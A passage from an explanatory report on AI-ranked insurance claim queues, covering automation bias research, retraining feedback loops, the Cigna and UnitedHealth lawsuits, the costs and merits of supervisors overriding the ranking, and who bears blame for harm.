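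Psychologists call it a commission error when someone follows a wrong prompt, and an omission error when someone fails to act because no prompt came. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that announced most events but stayed silent on a few. These students responded to 59% of the events the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. Both groups had the same accurate gauges in plain view throughout. A claims supervisor, by contrast, would have to open the file to see the equivalent evidence.

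In a queue of 300 claims with the error rates of the worked example, the software flags 51 claims, of which 24 are urgent and 27 are routine. It misses another six urgent claims among the 249 it leaves unflagged. A supervisor who has time for 30 files and reads only flagged ones will find about 16 false alarms and none of the six missed claims. If the supervisor instead picks 30 unflagged files at random, the chance that they include at least one missed claim is only about 54%, and the supervisor would still have to recognise it.

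A supervisor who reads only the top of the list can also lead the insurer to make the software worse. The supervisor sees that more than half the flags are false alarms and reasonably complains, so the insurer raises the threshold for flagging a claim. Out of every 100 claims, the software now flags six of the ten urgent ones and three of the 90 routine ones. Two thirds of flags are now correct, up from just under half, which satisfies the supervisor. But the software now misses four of the ten urgent claims instead of two, and in the queue with 9 arrivals a week, the average wait for urgent claims rises from 2.1 days to about 3.2.

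When a supervisor defers to a mistaken ranking, claimants can't easily make up for it because they don't know their place in the queue. Some will phone to ask what is happening, and the supervisor may then find the mistake. This helps people who know how to press an insurer, who aren't necessarily those in greatest need.

### How deference affects the next model

When staff follow the software, any urgent claims it misses are recorded as routine in its training data, and the error can grow each time the software is retrained.

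Suppose a model catches 80% of urgent claims and nobody corrects the other 20%. The next model catches 80% of the claims labelled urgent, which is only 64% of the truly urgent ones. In general, if the current model catches a share s of urgent claims and staff find and relabel a share q of those it misses, the next model catches:

0.8 × (s + q × (1 − s))

| Model | Urgent claims caught if staff correct none | If staff correct half of the misses | Catch rate the insurer measures |
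|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Second | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Third | 51% | 69% | 80% |
| Fourth | 41% | 68% | 80% |

With no corrections, the true rate keeps falling towards zero. If staff correct half of the misses, it levels off at about 67%. The insurer measures 80% every time, since its test files share the faulty labels. (The first model's 80% is accurate only because this example starts with correct records.)

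In practice, several things slow the decline during retraining. Insurers keep older files in the training data, some neglected households keep phoning until someone upgrades their claim, and a badly damaged house may eventually produce a large bill that contradicts the routine label. Some insurers may speed the decline by treating each accepted recommendation as confirmation that the software was right. A supervisor who approves everything then produces a record full of apparent successes.

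Police forces have met a similar problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses a system that sends officers wherever earlier patrols found the most crime. It proves that such a system can keep sending officers to the same districts regardless of the true crime rates, because patrols find crime only where they go. Fraud referrals are the closest parallel in insurance. If investigators accept every referral and never look at other claims, the next model will find fraud in the same kinds of claim as the last one.

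### Experiments on people who check AI advice

The following experiments show how people treat advice they can check. None involved a supervisor with a queue of insurance claims, who would have the harder task of searching for errors among unflagged claims.

Earlier research gives little reason to assume that adding a person improves decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, which is conventionally a small effect. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among options, as a supervisor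 does. These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI was weaker than today's, but the pattern arose because people often don't know when to trust the AI, and that is probably still true.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written patient cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model since replaced by newer ones. One group saw recommendations without errors, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group shown errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference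 was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, about 7 to 21).

The trial is small, but the doctors were trained, the recommendations were optional, and each case contained the facts needed to spot the error. The researchers planted an error in half the cases, far more often than a good claims system would make one. A doctor also examined every patient file, while a supervisor who skips the back of the queue can't spot errors in the claims there.

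Experience gives some protection against following a system's wrong suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced readers chose the right rating 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, they chose the right rating 20% and 46% of the time, respectively. An insurer might therefore do better to have its most experienced handler check the system's output, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

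The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but participants' own biases still affected them.

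In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. A claims supervisor might face the same conflict between a claimant's need and the insurer's costs. Discrimination would be even harder to notice in a claims queue than in recruitment, where a recruiter comparing two candidates can see both. A supervisor reading one low-ranked claim can't tell that the software also ranks similar households low.

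*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used a task somewhat closer to prioritisation. Its 528 participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one racial group, participants favoured the same group in up to about 90% of cases. Like a supervisor, they decided who would get attention first, but they could see all five candidates at once, and the candidates' positions didn't change while they chose.

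### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Two American court cases are the best-documented disputes about deference in insurance. Both concern refusals to pay for health care, not the order in which an insurer handles claims, and neither has reached trial.

The health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx to compare treatments with patients' diagnoses. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, their report cited documents showing that Cigna doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

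Patients then sued, alleging that Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide their claims but had let PxDx decide instead. Cigna told the court that the news report was "misleading and inflammatory" and that the patients had misunderstood how and when it uses the process. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it uses the process to help pay for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

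No court has decided whether the 1.2-second figure is correct. The most important ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), in which the judge mostly had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because, by the patients' own account, its doctors used PxDx to deny claims. The judge disagreed, holding that reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. He allowed the claim that Cigna had breached its duty to members to go ahead.

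Cigna also won important points. The judge dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found, on the evidence before him, that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six, who had apparently blamed the software for decisions Cigna made in another way. A Cigna medical officer had testified that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, and there were no such letters for those three.

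According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named patients remained in the case in August, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed that the patients file their request to represent a larger class by 29 October 2026. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

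The judge was interpreting the wording of a health plan, and few insurers promise that a specific kind of professional will decide the order of claims. But a supervisor who approves a list of 300 claims in six minutes also averages 1.2 seconds per claim, and is approving the ranking without reviewing it.

### UnitedHealth and the 90% figure

The second case concerns nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, by comparing them with about six million other patients in a database. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people.

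Potter (2026), a longstanding critic of the insurance industry, describes the complaint in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family alleges that it then ended his cover because of the tool's prediction. The family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

As Potter explains, the "90% error rate" that many accounts of the case attribute to nH Predict is the plaintiffs' allegation about appeals. They allege that patients who appealed against these denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. No court has found either figure to be true. Even if both are correct, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%. For every 10,000 denials, 20 patients would have appealed and 18 would have won, leaving 9,980 denials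 that nobody reviewed on appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal may include medical evidence that the first reviewer never had.

A similar gap appears across Medicare Advantage. Potter cites 2023 figures showing that patients or doctors appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. In claims prioritisation, the insurer has no appeals to count.

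The allegations about staff targets are more relevant to deference. According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, a staff member could still have approved a longer stay for one patient, but would have had to offset it with shorter stays for others.

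UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later in the case. The court ordered the company to hand over documents from November 2017 onward on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations on this kind of care. The company must also disclose whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, but it can keep the source code and data private. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reported that the company needed extra time because the records went back nearly nine years.

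The order also cites a US Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how much of the increase the tool caused or whether the additional denials were wrong.

Only the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survive. They depend on UnitedHealth's written statement to members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review they were promised. UnitedHealth wanted to raise the filed-rate doctrine, a defence that limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator, and the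 court allowed it to amend its answer on 1 September 2026 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

Under the court's May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because the judge asked both sides in September to propose extensions.

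A claims team could easily adopt a similar target without intending harm. If managers expected handlers to follow the software's order for 99% of claims, a supervisor could move only three claims in a list of 300. The list in the worked example contains six missed urgent claims, so even a supervisor who found all six would have to leave three where they were or miss the target.

### Does required oversight protect bad systems?

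Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that staff keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that most of them relied on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests they can't do reliably.

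Green then argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work gives a faulty system undeserved legitimacy. An agency can adopt a tool that would be unacceptable on its own because an employee is supposed to catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the employee takes the blame instead of the people who chose or built the tool. Green would require the agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that its proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval.

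Green wrote about governments, but insurers can also cite human oversight to answer concerns about a system. If a regulator asked about vulnerable people, an insurer that ranks flooded homes by expected loss could point to the supervisor who can change the order. That answer would be true, but if the supervisor has time to read only 30 of 300 claims, it gives little protection to a man on home oxygen. Without a supervisor to point to, the insurer might also have corrected its definition of urgency.

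The main reply is that people do catch errors when they know something the software doesn't. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a US child welfare hotline who decided which reports needed an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. They also had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Because staff considered every report individually when deciding whether it needed an investigation, the study is good evidence for reviewing the claims that reach a handler, but weaker evidence that a supervisor would find the ones that don't.

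The results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected also complicate Green's argument, because people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the system at the task. Oversight seems to fail mostly when the person is slower and less accurate than the system and works from the same information. Green's demand for evidence is a fair response to both sets of findings, because it would let insurers keep reviews that work. An insurer could test its review by checking how many known ranking errors its supervisors find. An insurer that has never done this has little basis for presenting the supervisor as a safeguard.

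### When deferring is the better choice

A supervisor should generally accept the ranking when the system is measurably better at the task and the supervisor knows nothing that the system doesn't. Suppose the software correctly sorts 80% of doubtful claims into urgent and routine, the supervisor gets 70% right from the same files, and the two make errors independently. They will disagree on 38 claims in every 100, and the software will be right on 24 of these and the supervisor on 14. A supervisor who overrode the software at every disagreement would therefore get ten more claims wrong per 100 than one who always deferred.

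The software's 80% measures its performance on files where it and the supervisor saw the same facts. It doesn't apply to a claim when the supervisor has extra information, for example if a neighbour has just phoned to say that the power is off in house C.

It is hard to show that software ranks claims measurably better than a supervisor does. The test has to include low-ranked claims, and the insurer has to repeat it when conditions change, because a model that performed well on burst pipes may do badly in the first week of a flood. The comparison also makes sense only if both rankings use the same definition of urgency. A supervisor who thinks medical need should come first has no reason to defer to software that ranks by expected loss, however accurate it is.

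When the conditions do hold, supervisors would do better to phone households whose first reports were incomplete than to reread flood depths that the software has already scored, because a call may provide information that the software didn't have.

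## What happens when supervisors overrule the system?

Suppose a supervisor phones a household whose first report was incomplete, learns that the heating is off and a baby is ill, and moves the claim up the queue. The family gets help sooner, but every household the claim passes waits longer. The override does good overall only if the benefit to the family outweighs the harm from those longer waits.

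### What one override costs

The comparison behind the priority index, which divides a claim's daily delay cost by its handling time, also gives a test for a single move. When a claim passes a group of others, staff finish it earlier by the time those claims take to handle. They finish each of the others later by the time the moved claim takes. So the move pays if:

moved claim's daily delay cost × handling time of the claims it passes > its own handling time × their combined daily delay cost

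Suppose each day of delay to the family's claim costs £200, and the claim takes half a day to process. It moves ahead of eight claims that each cost £20 per day of delay and take a quarter of a day. Those eight take two days in total, so the family's claim is handled two days sooner, saving £400. The other households each wait half a day longer, at a combined £160 a day, which costs them £80 in total.

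That is a comfortable margin, but changing any one of the four numbers far enough makes the override fail:

| Change to the example | Gain | Cost | Does the move pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £400 | £80 | Yes |
| The moved claim needs three days' work | £400 | £480 | No |
| The moved claim costs £35 a day | £70 | £80 | No |
| Each passed claim takes 20 minutes of an eight-hour day | £67 | £80 | No |
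| Each passed claim costs £110 a day | £400 | £440 | No |

A supervisor can also move a claim too far forward even when the move saves money overall. If the claim at the front of the eight also costs £200 a day and needs only a quarter of a day, passing all eight produces a net gain of £230, while stopping just behind the front claim produces £280. Supervisors who habitually send a claim "to the top" will sometimes make this mistake.

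A supervisor usually only suspects that a claim is urgent. If an urgent claim costs £200 a day and a routine one £20, moving a doubtful claim ahead of the eight routine ones pays when the chance that it is urgent exceeds one in nine. Moving a flagged claim behind the same eight pays only when that chance is below one in nine, so the supervisor should be about 89% sure that the flag is a false alarm. With these figures, supervisors need much stronger evidence to move a claim down than to move one up.

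Supervisors who move unflagged claims up need only one in nine of them to be urgent to break even, but choosing at random would not achieve that. In the worked example, 2 of every 83 unflagged claims are urgent, so each random move would gain about £49 on average and cost the other households £80.

The test leaves out the time it takes to find the claim and decide to move it.

### When radiologists chose their own order

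The largest study of people departing from a set order comes from radiology. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by doctors who had a list of scans to read but could read them out of order. The list ran in order of arrival, according to Health Imaging, a trade publication. The doctors favoured scans similar to others they were reading and scans they expected to finish quickly. They departed from the list more often as they gained experience.

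Doctors may depart from the list more on difficult days, so comparing scans read in and out of order could be misleading. However, scans reached the doctors' queues at random, so chance determined whether a tempting quick scan was waiting. The researchers used this randomness to isolate the effect of picking one out of order.

Health Imaging reported that picking their own cases raised doctors' reading times by 13%, and that keeping to the list could have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year and increased its annual profit by 3%.

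How much a doctor slowed down depended on which scan they picked. In one model in their online appendix, Ibanez and colleagues estimate that a doctor with little experience took about 8% longer over a scan picked out of order, and about 12% longer if it was the quickest one available. Doctors read slightly faster when similar scans happened to follow each other on the list, but when they grouped similar scans themselves, picking them took more time than the repetition saved. The slowdown shrank slowly with experience, by about 0.6 of a percentage point for every 20,000 scans. The researchers also did not find that a doctor's earlier departures from the list made later reading faster.

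The study measured how long the work took, not the harm that delay did to patients. A doctor who spent a minute finding a probable stroke case and read it first would count as less productive, even if the patient benefited greatly. The list was also ordered by arrival time, so the result doesn't show what happens when doctors overrule a good AI ranking.

The study is more relevant to claims handlers who choose their own next file than to a supervisor who re-sorts the list once each morning, because handlers spend time searching each time they choose. In the worked example with 9 arrivals a week, if handlers picked a quarter of their files out of order and each of those took 13% longer, the average wait would rise from 6.3 days to about 9.5. If they picked every file that way, work would arrive faster than they could finish it.

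### Are people right when they overrule an algorithm?

Overruling an algorithm might be worth the lost time if people did it at the right moments. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car spare parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions overall. They were more profitable than the tool's decisions for products whose sales were still growing, but less profitable for mature and declining products.

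One likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to use, while a merchant may know why customers are buying it. By the same reasoning, a claims supervisor is more likely to improve on the software's ranking in the first week of an unusual flood than when handling routine burst pipes. The retailer's measure was profit, though, and a claims ranking that raised the insurer's profit could still delay help to a household that should have come first.

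The most detailed evidence on who overrides algorithms well concerns American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether the judges' overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations.

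A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even with good judgement, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they used the fact that cases were assigned to judges almost at random and some judges released far more people than others.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

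The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The researchers trained a second model to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model's version of their decisions, so the extra information was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than the model's version of theirs, which suggests that the extra information made their decisions worse. They gave too little weight to aggravating risk factors and too much to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

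A claims supervisor could react in the same way. If a missed leak brought down a ceiling last week, every file that mentions a ceiling may look urgent this week. The bail figures don't apply to claims, because judges decide an outcome rather than the order in which cases are handled, and a claims model may be better or worse than the bail model in that city.

Child welfare screeners did better when a technical fault, described in the previous section, gave them some wrong risk scores. They resisted many of these scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues show that they did so selectively. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, on a scale of 1 to 20, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% otherwise. After investigation, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases whose displayed score was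 too low and in 15% of the others, so the screeners had generally picked families who needed attention.

Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. The software labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

The staff could open the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts probably helped, but they studied past decisions, so they couldn't vary either one. Newer staff who have never worked without a score might not do as well. The researchers also identified errors by comparing scores with a corrected score, which is only a prediction.

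The county investigated about 45% of these cases both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it did not have the staff to investigate more. Each extra investigation therefore left less capacity to investigate other families, much as moving one claim up the queue delays the rest.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges, found little effect in either direction. It describes the first randomised field trial of algorithmic risk scores in court, in which judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendation. The review also found frequent overrides, limited evidence on when they help, and no sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools. This contrasts with the experiments on automation bias, perhaps because a judge considers every case individually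 and is used to being responsible for the decision.

### An experiment inside an insurer

The closest evidence from insurance comes from the Asociación Chilena de Seguridad (ACHS), although it concerns outcome decisions. ACHS is a non-profit organisation that insures about 2.6 million workers in Chile against accidents at work. Its clinic doctors decide whether an injury is work-related, and therefore whether the insurance covers it. In November 2019, ACHS introduced an alert for doctors in 25 of its 82 clinics, chosen at random. The alert appeared when a doctor entered a diagnosis that ACHS had seldom covered. The doctor could still approve the claim.

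Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, found that the approval rate for these diagnoses fell from 35% to about 31%. A committee in each clinic reviews the doctors' decisions and can reverse them. Before the alert, it reversed about 3% of them. The alert cut that rate by about 2 percentage points, or about 1 point after allowing for a change in other diagnoses.

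The doctors' decisions thus moved closer to the committee's view. But the committee overturned refusals in only 0.3% of visits, so a doctor who followed the alert and wrongly refused a claim would rarely have been counted as mistaken. The experiment therefore can't establish that injured workers got better decisions.

The doctors who changed most were those who had worked longest for the insurer and those who had previously approved the most claims. Long-serving doctors should have learned the least from an alert about past approval rates, so Alé-Chilet and colleagues take their response as a sign that the alert worked partly by changing what doctors wanted to do, for example because they preferred to comply. A warning that appears when a supervisor tries to move a claim could similarly discourage good overrides along with bad ones.

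The committee's own work is also prioritised by an algorithm. It meets every day and reviews the previous day's cases in the order the algorithm sets until its time runs out, so it may never review a wrong decision near the bottom of the list.

### Good and bad grounds for an override

The best reason to overrule the system is a fact it lacks, such as the power cut at house C that the neighbour called about, or a loss adjuster's report that a wall has started to move. The supervisor should first check that the system doesn't already have the fact. If the software already gives extra weight to residents over 75, moving a claim up because the owner is 82 counts her age twice.

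A supervisor who sees a pattern of faulty route decisions should pull out every claim of the affected type, since fixing only those that a handler happens to notice leaves the rest in the wrong place. Ahmad Jackson, a former claims worker at a large American insurer, described such a pattern to Taylor (2026) in *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*. After his employer began using AI to take first reports of losses, he said, he and his colleagues had to send an influx of misclassified claims to the right department.

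A legal deadline is also a good reason to move a claim forward, but often only part of the work needs to move. If the first step needed to meet California's 15-day limit takes ten minutes of an eight-hour day, doing it before the eight routine claims costs those claimants about £3 in total. Doing the whole file first, which takes half a day, would cost them £80, and the rest of the work may not be due for weeks.

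Doing easy files first is harder to judge, because the priority index does favour short jobs. It becomes a problem when a handler considers only the effort. A spoiled-food claim that costs £5 a day and takes a tenth of a day has an index of 50, while the family's claim in the example has an index of 400. Clearing ten food claims first would make the day's figures look good but leave the family waiting another day. KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Task Selection and Workload* that focusing on completing easy tasks hurts long-term performance.

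Pay can also distort the order. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes a study of more than 2.1 million scans that off-site radiologists chose from a shared pool. Imaging Technology News explains that off-site radiologists often earn a fixed sum per scan, however long it takes. An insurer that pays outside adjusters per file, or rewards handlers for the number they close, gives them a similar reason to leave difficult claims until last.

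How forcefully a claimant complains is a poor guide to need, though the call may contain useful information. The supervisor should act on a new fact, such as sewage coming up through the floor, but a repeated complaint about the wait adds nothing new about the house. Moving a claim ahead of an identical one because of such a complaint delays the other household by as much as it helps the caller. Supervisors can test their decision by asking whether they would have moved the claim if the same information had arrived in a short email.

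A supervisor may overrule the system for poor reasons that they wouldn't admit to or may not notice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on sentencing in Virginia in which departures from an algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. In a claims queue, supervisors' sympathy for people who resemble them could create a similar disparity, and no single override would look suspicious.

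A supervisor's dislike of the tool applies equally to every claim, so it isn't a reason to move a particular one. People tend to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than they are, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. A supervisor who has seen the software misplace a claim should check whether it has misplaced similar ones instead of distrusting the whole list.

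### What claims staff think of AI

Many claims staff who write about AI online dislike it. Claims adjusters were the occupation most critical of AI in an August 2026 analysis by Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. According to Claims Journal (2026), 98% of adjusters' comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs. One reviewer complained of often spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes "because supervisors don't verify anything".

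These figures describe the people who chose to write a review, and someone with a grievance has more reason to write one. According to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), Glassdoor also counted comments listed under a job's "cons" as critical and those under its "pros" as positive. The 98% therefore doesn't measure the share of all adjusters who dislike AI or how often the software is wrong.

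The comments also mix opinions about software with opinions about employers. A quarter of Glassdoor reviews that listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs. Across all jobs, reviewers who criticised AI rated their senior management 1.9 on average, compared with 4.0 from those who praised AI. Adjusters have particular reason to worry, since Taylor reports that employment in the occupation fell by 21% in the year to May 2026. Some may resent a tool that works well, because they expect it to replace them.

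Resentment could lead staff to override good rankings, but nobody has measured whether it does. Scepticism can also help, as it did in the data-labelling experiment in the previous section. Taylor's interviews suggest that adjusters' views are less uniform than one would expect from the 98% figure. Jackson uses AI for what he calls "nuisance calls", such as extending a claimant's car rental by a few days.

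### Why the override rate is a poor measure of oversight

An insurer cannot tell from the override rate alone whether its supervisors are doing their job. The rate could be low because supervisors never check the ranking or because the ranking is good, and it could be high because they check carefully, the model is failing or staff ignore the tool.

Two supervisors who overrule the system equally often can have opposite effects. Suppose each moves ten claims up in a queue of 300, and each move passes eight routine claims, as in the earlier example. Moving a truly urgent claim gains £320 after subtracting the cost to the others, and moving a routine one loses £40. If three of the first supervisor's ten claims are urgent, the moves gain £680 in total. If the second supervisor moves only routine claims, the households in that queue are £400 worse off overall than if the list had been left alone.

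The bail study found this pattern in real decisions. Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who did worse overrode it at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the override rate did not show which judges were good. In hiring, however, managers who overrode a recommendation more often ended up with worse hires, according to research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) cited by Angelova and colleagues.

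The override rate also depends on what the insurer counts. A supervisor who opens 30 of the 300 files in the queue and moves ten has overridden 3% of the queue, or 33% of the files opened. If a fault strips the vulnerability flag from 60 claims and the supervisor returns them all to their correct places, the day's rate is 20% of the queue, although the supervisor made only one decision.

No fixed target for the override rate would work, because the right rate depends on how many errors the software makes. In the worked example, a queue of 300 claims contains six missed urgent claims and 27 false alarms, so a supervisor who knew how urgent every claim was would move 33 of them, or 11%. The figure would be lower after a successful update to the model, and it might be much higher in the first days of an unfamiliar kind of flood.

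An overall override rate is less informative than a comparison of how often staff override the system when it is wrong and when it is right. In the child welfare study, staff declined to investigate 34% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. This difference shows that staff had some ability to spot the errors. The researchers could calculate the difference only because they could work out afterwards what the scores should have been.

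Insurers rarely have such a record, and a successful override can remove the evidence that it was needed. If a supervisor moves up a water damage claim and early drying keeps the damage small, the file looks like a routine claim that was moved up for no good reason.

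## Who answers for harm when the order was wrong?

Suppose nobody moves the claim from house C up the queue. The software ranks claims by the share of the building's value that the flood destroyed, so the man on home oxygen is 280th of 300. On the ninth day without power, an ambulance takes him to hospital. An early call from a handler would have put him in a hotel with electricity.

Several parties contributed to that wait. The handler worked through the list in order, and the supervisor, who had time to read 30 files, left the list unchanged. The claims executive had approved the definition of urgency and decided how many people would check the ranking. The insurer had promised to deal with the claim, and a software supplier had built the model and chosen its default settings.

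### Authority, liability and blame

When a claimant is harmed because the queue was in the wrong order, final authority, legal liability and blame often belong to different parties. Final authority belongs to whoever could have decided the claimant's place in the queue, legal liability to whoever must compensate the claimant, and blame to whoever other people hold at fault.

| Party | Could it have changed his place? | Would it owe him compensation? | Would people blame it? |
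|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | Only by alerting the supervisor | Rarely | Yes, if the handler had read about the oxygen |
| Supervisor | Yes | Rarely | Yes, as the person in charge of the list |
| Claims executive | Yes, by changing the definition or the staffing | Rarely, but a regulator may act | Only if someone looks beyond the single claim |
| Insurer | Yes, through its staff | Yes, if it broke a duty to him | Yes, if the case becomes public |
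| Supplier | Not for one claim, but it chose the defaults | Uncertain | Seldom, since he may not know it exists |

The insurer is usually liable because the policy is a contract between it and the household. The insurer also generally answers for mistakes its employees make at work. American courts mostly don't let a policyholder sue an individual handler for breaking the insurer's duty of good faith, although some states allow other claims against handlers.

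A harmful mistake doesn't always make anyone liable. If a reasonable ranking system makes an error and a family waits two extra days, the insurer may still have handled the claim within a reasonable time. The family would then probably have no legal claim for the loss it suffered.

### The moral crumple zone

In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described how the wrong person can be blamed for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the technology and its makers.

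One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had been monitoring an automated flight suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, but attributing the crash only to pilot error leaves out how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and left them with a confusing emergency.

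A claims supervisor can easily end up in the same position. The insurer's records show who was in charge of the queue that day, but may not show who chose the definition of urgency or set the staffing budget. If the supervisor picked 30 of the 300 files at random, they had a 10% chance of opening the man's file, so blaming them for missing it mostly means blaming them for the staffing level.

Some supervisors do deserve the blame, though. If a handler had passed on a note about the oxygen and the supervisor had ignored it, the supervisor would have had both the information and the power to act.

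Blame also depends on whether the supervisor agreed with the software. The earlier experiment with mock jurors suggests that outsiders may blame a supervisor less for accepting a bad ranking than for overruling a good one.

### Huskey v. State Farm

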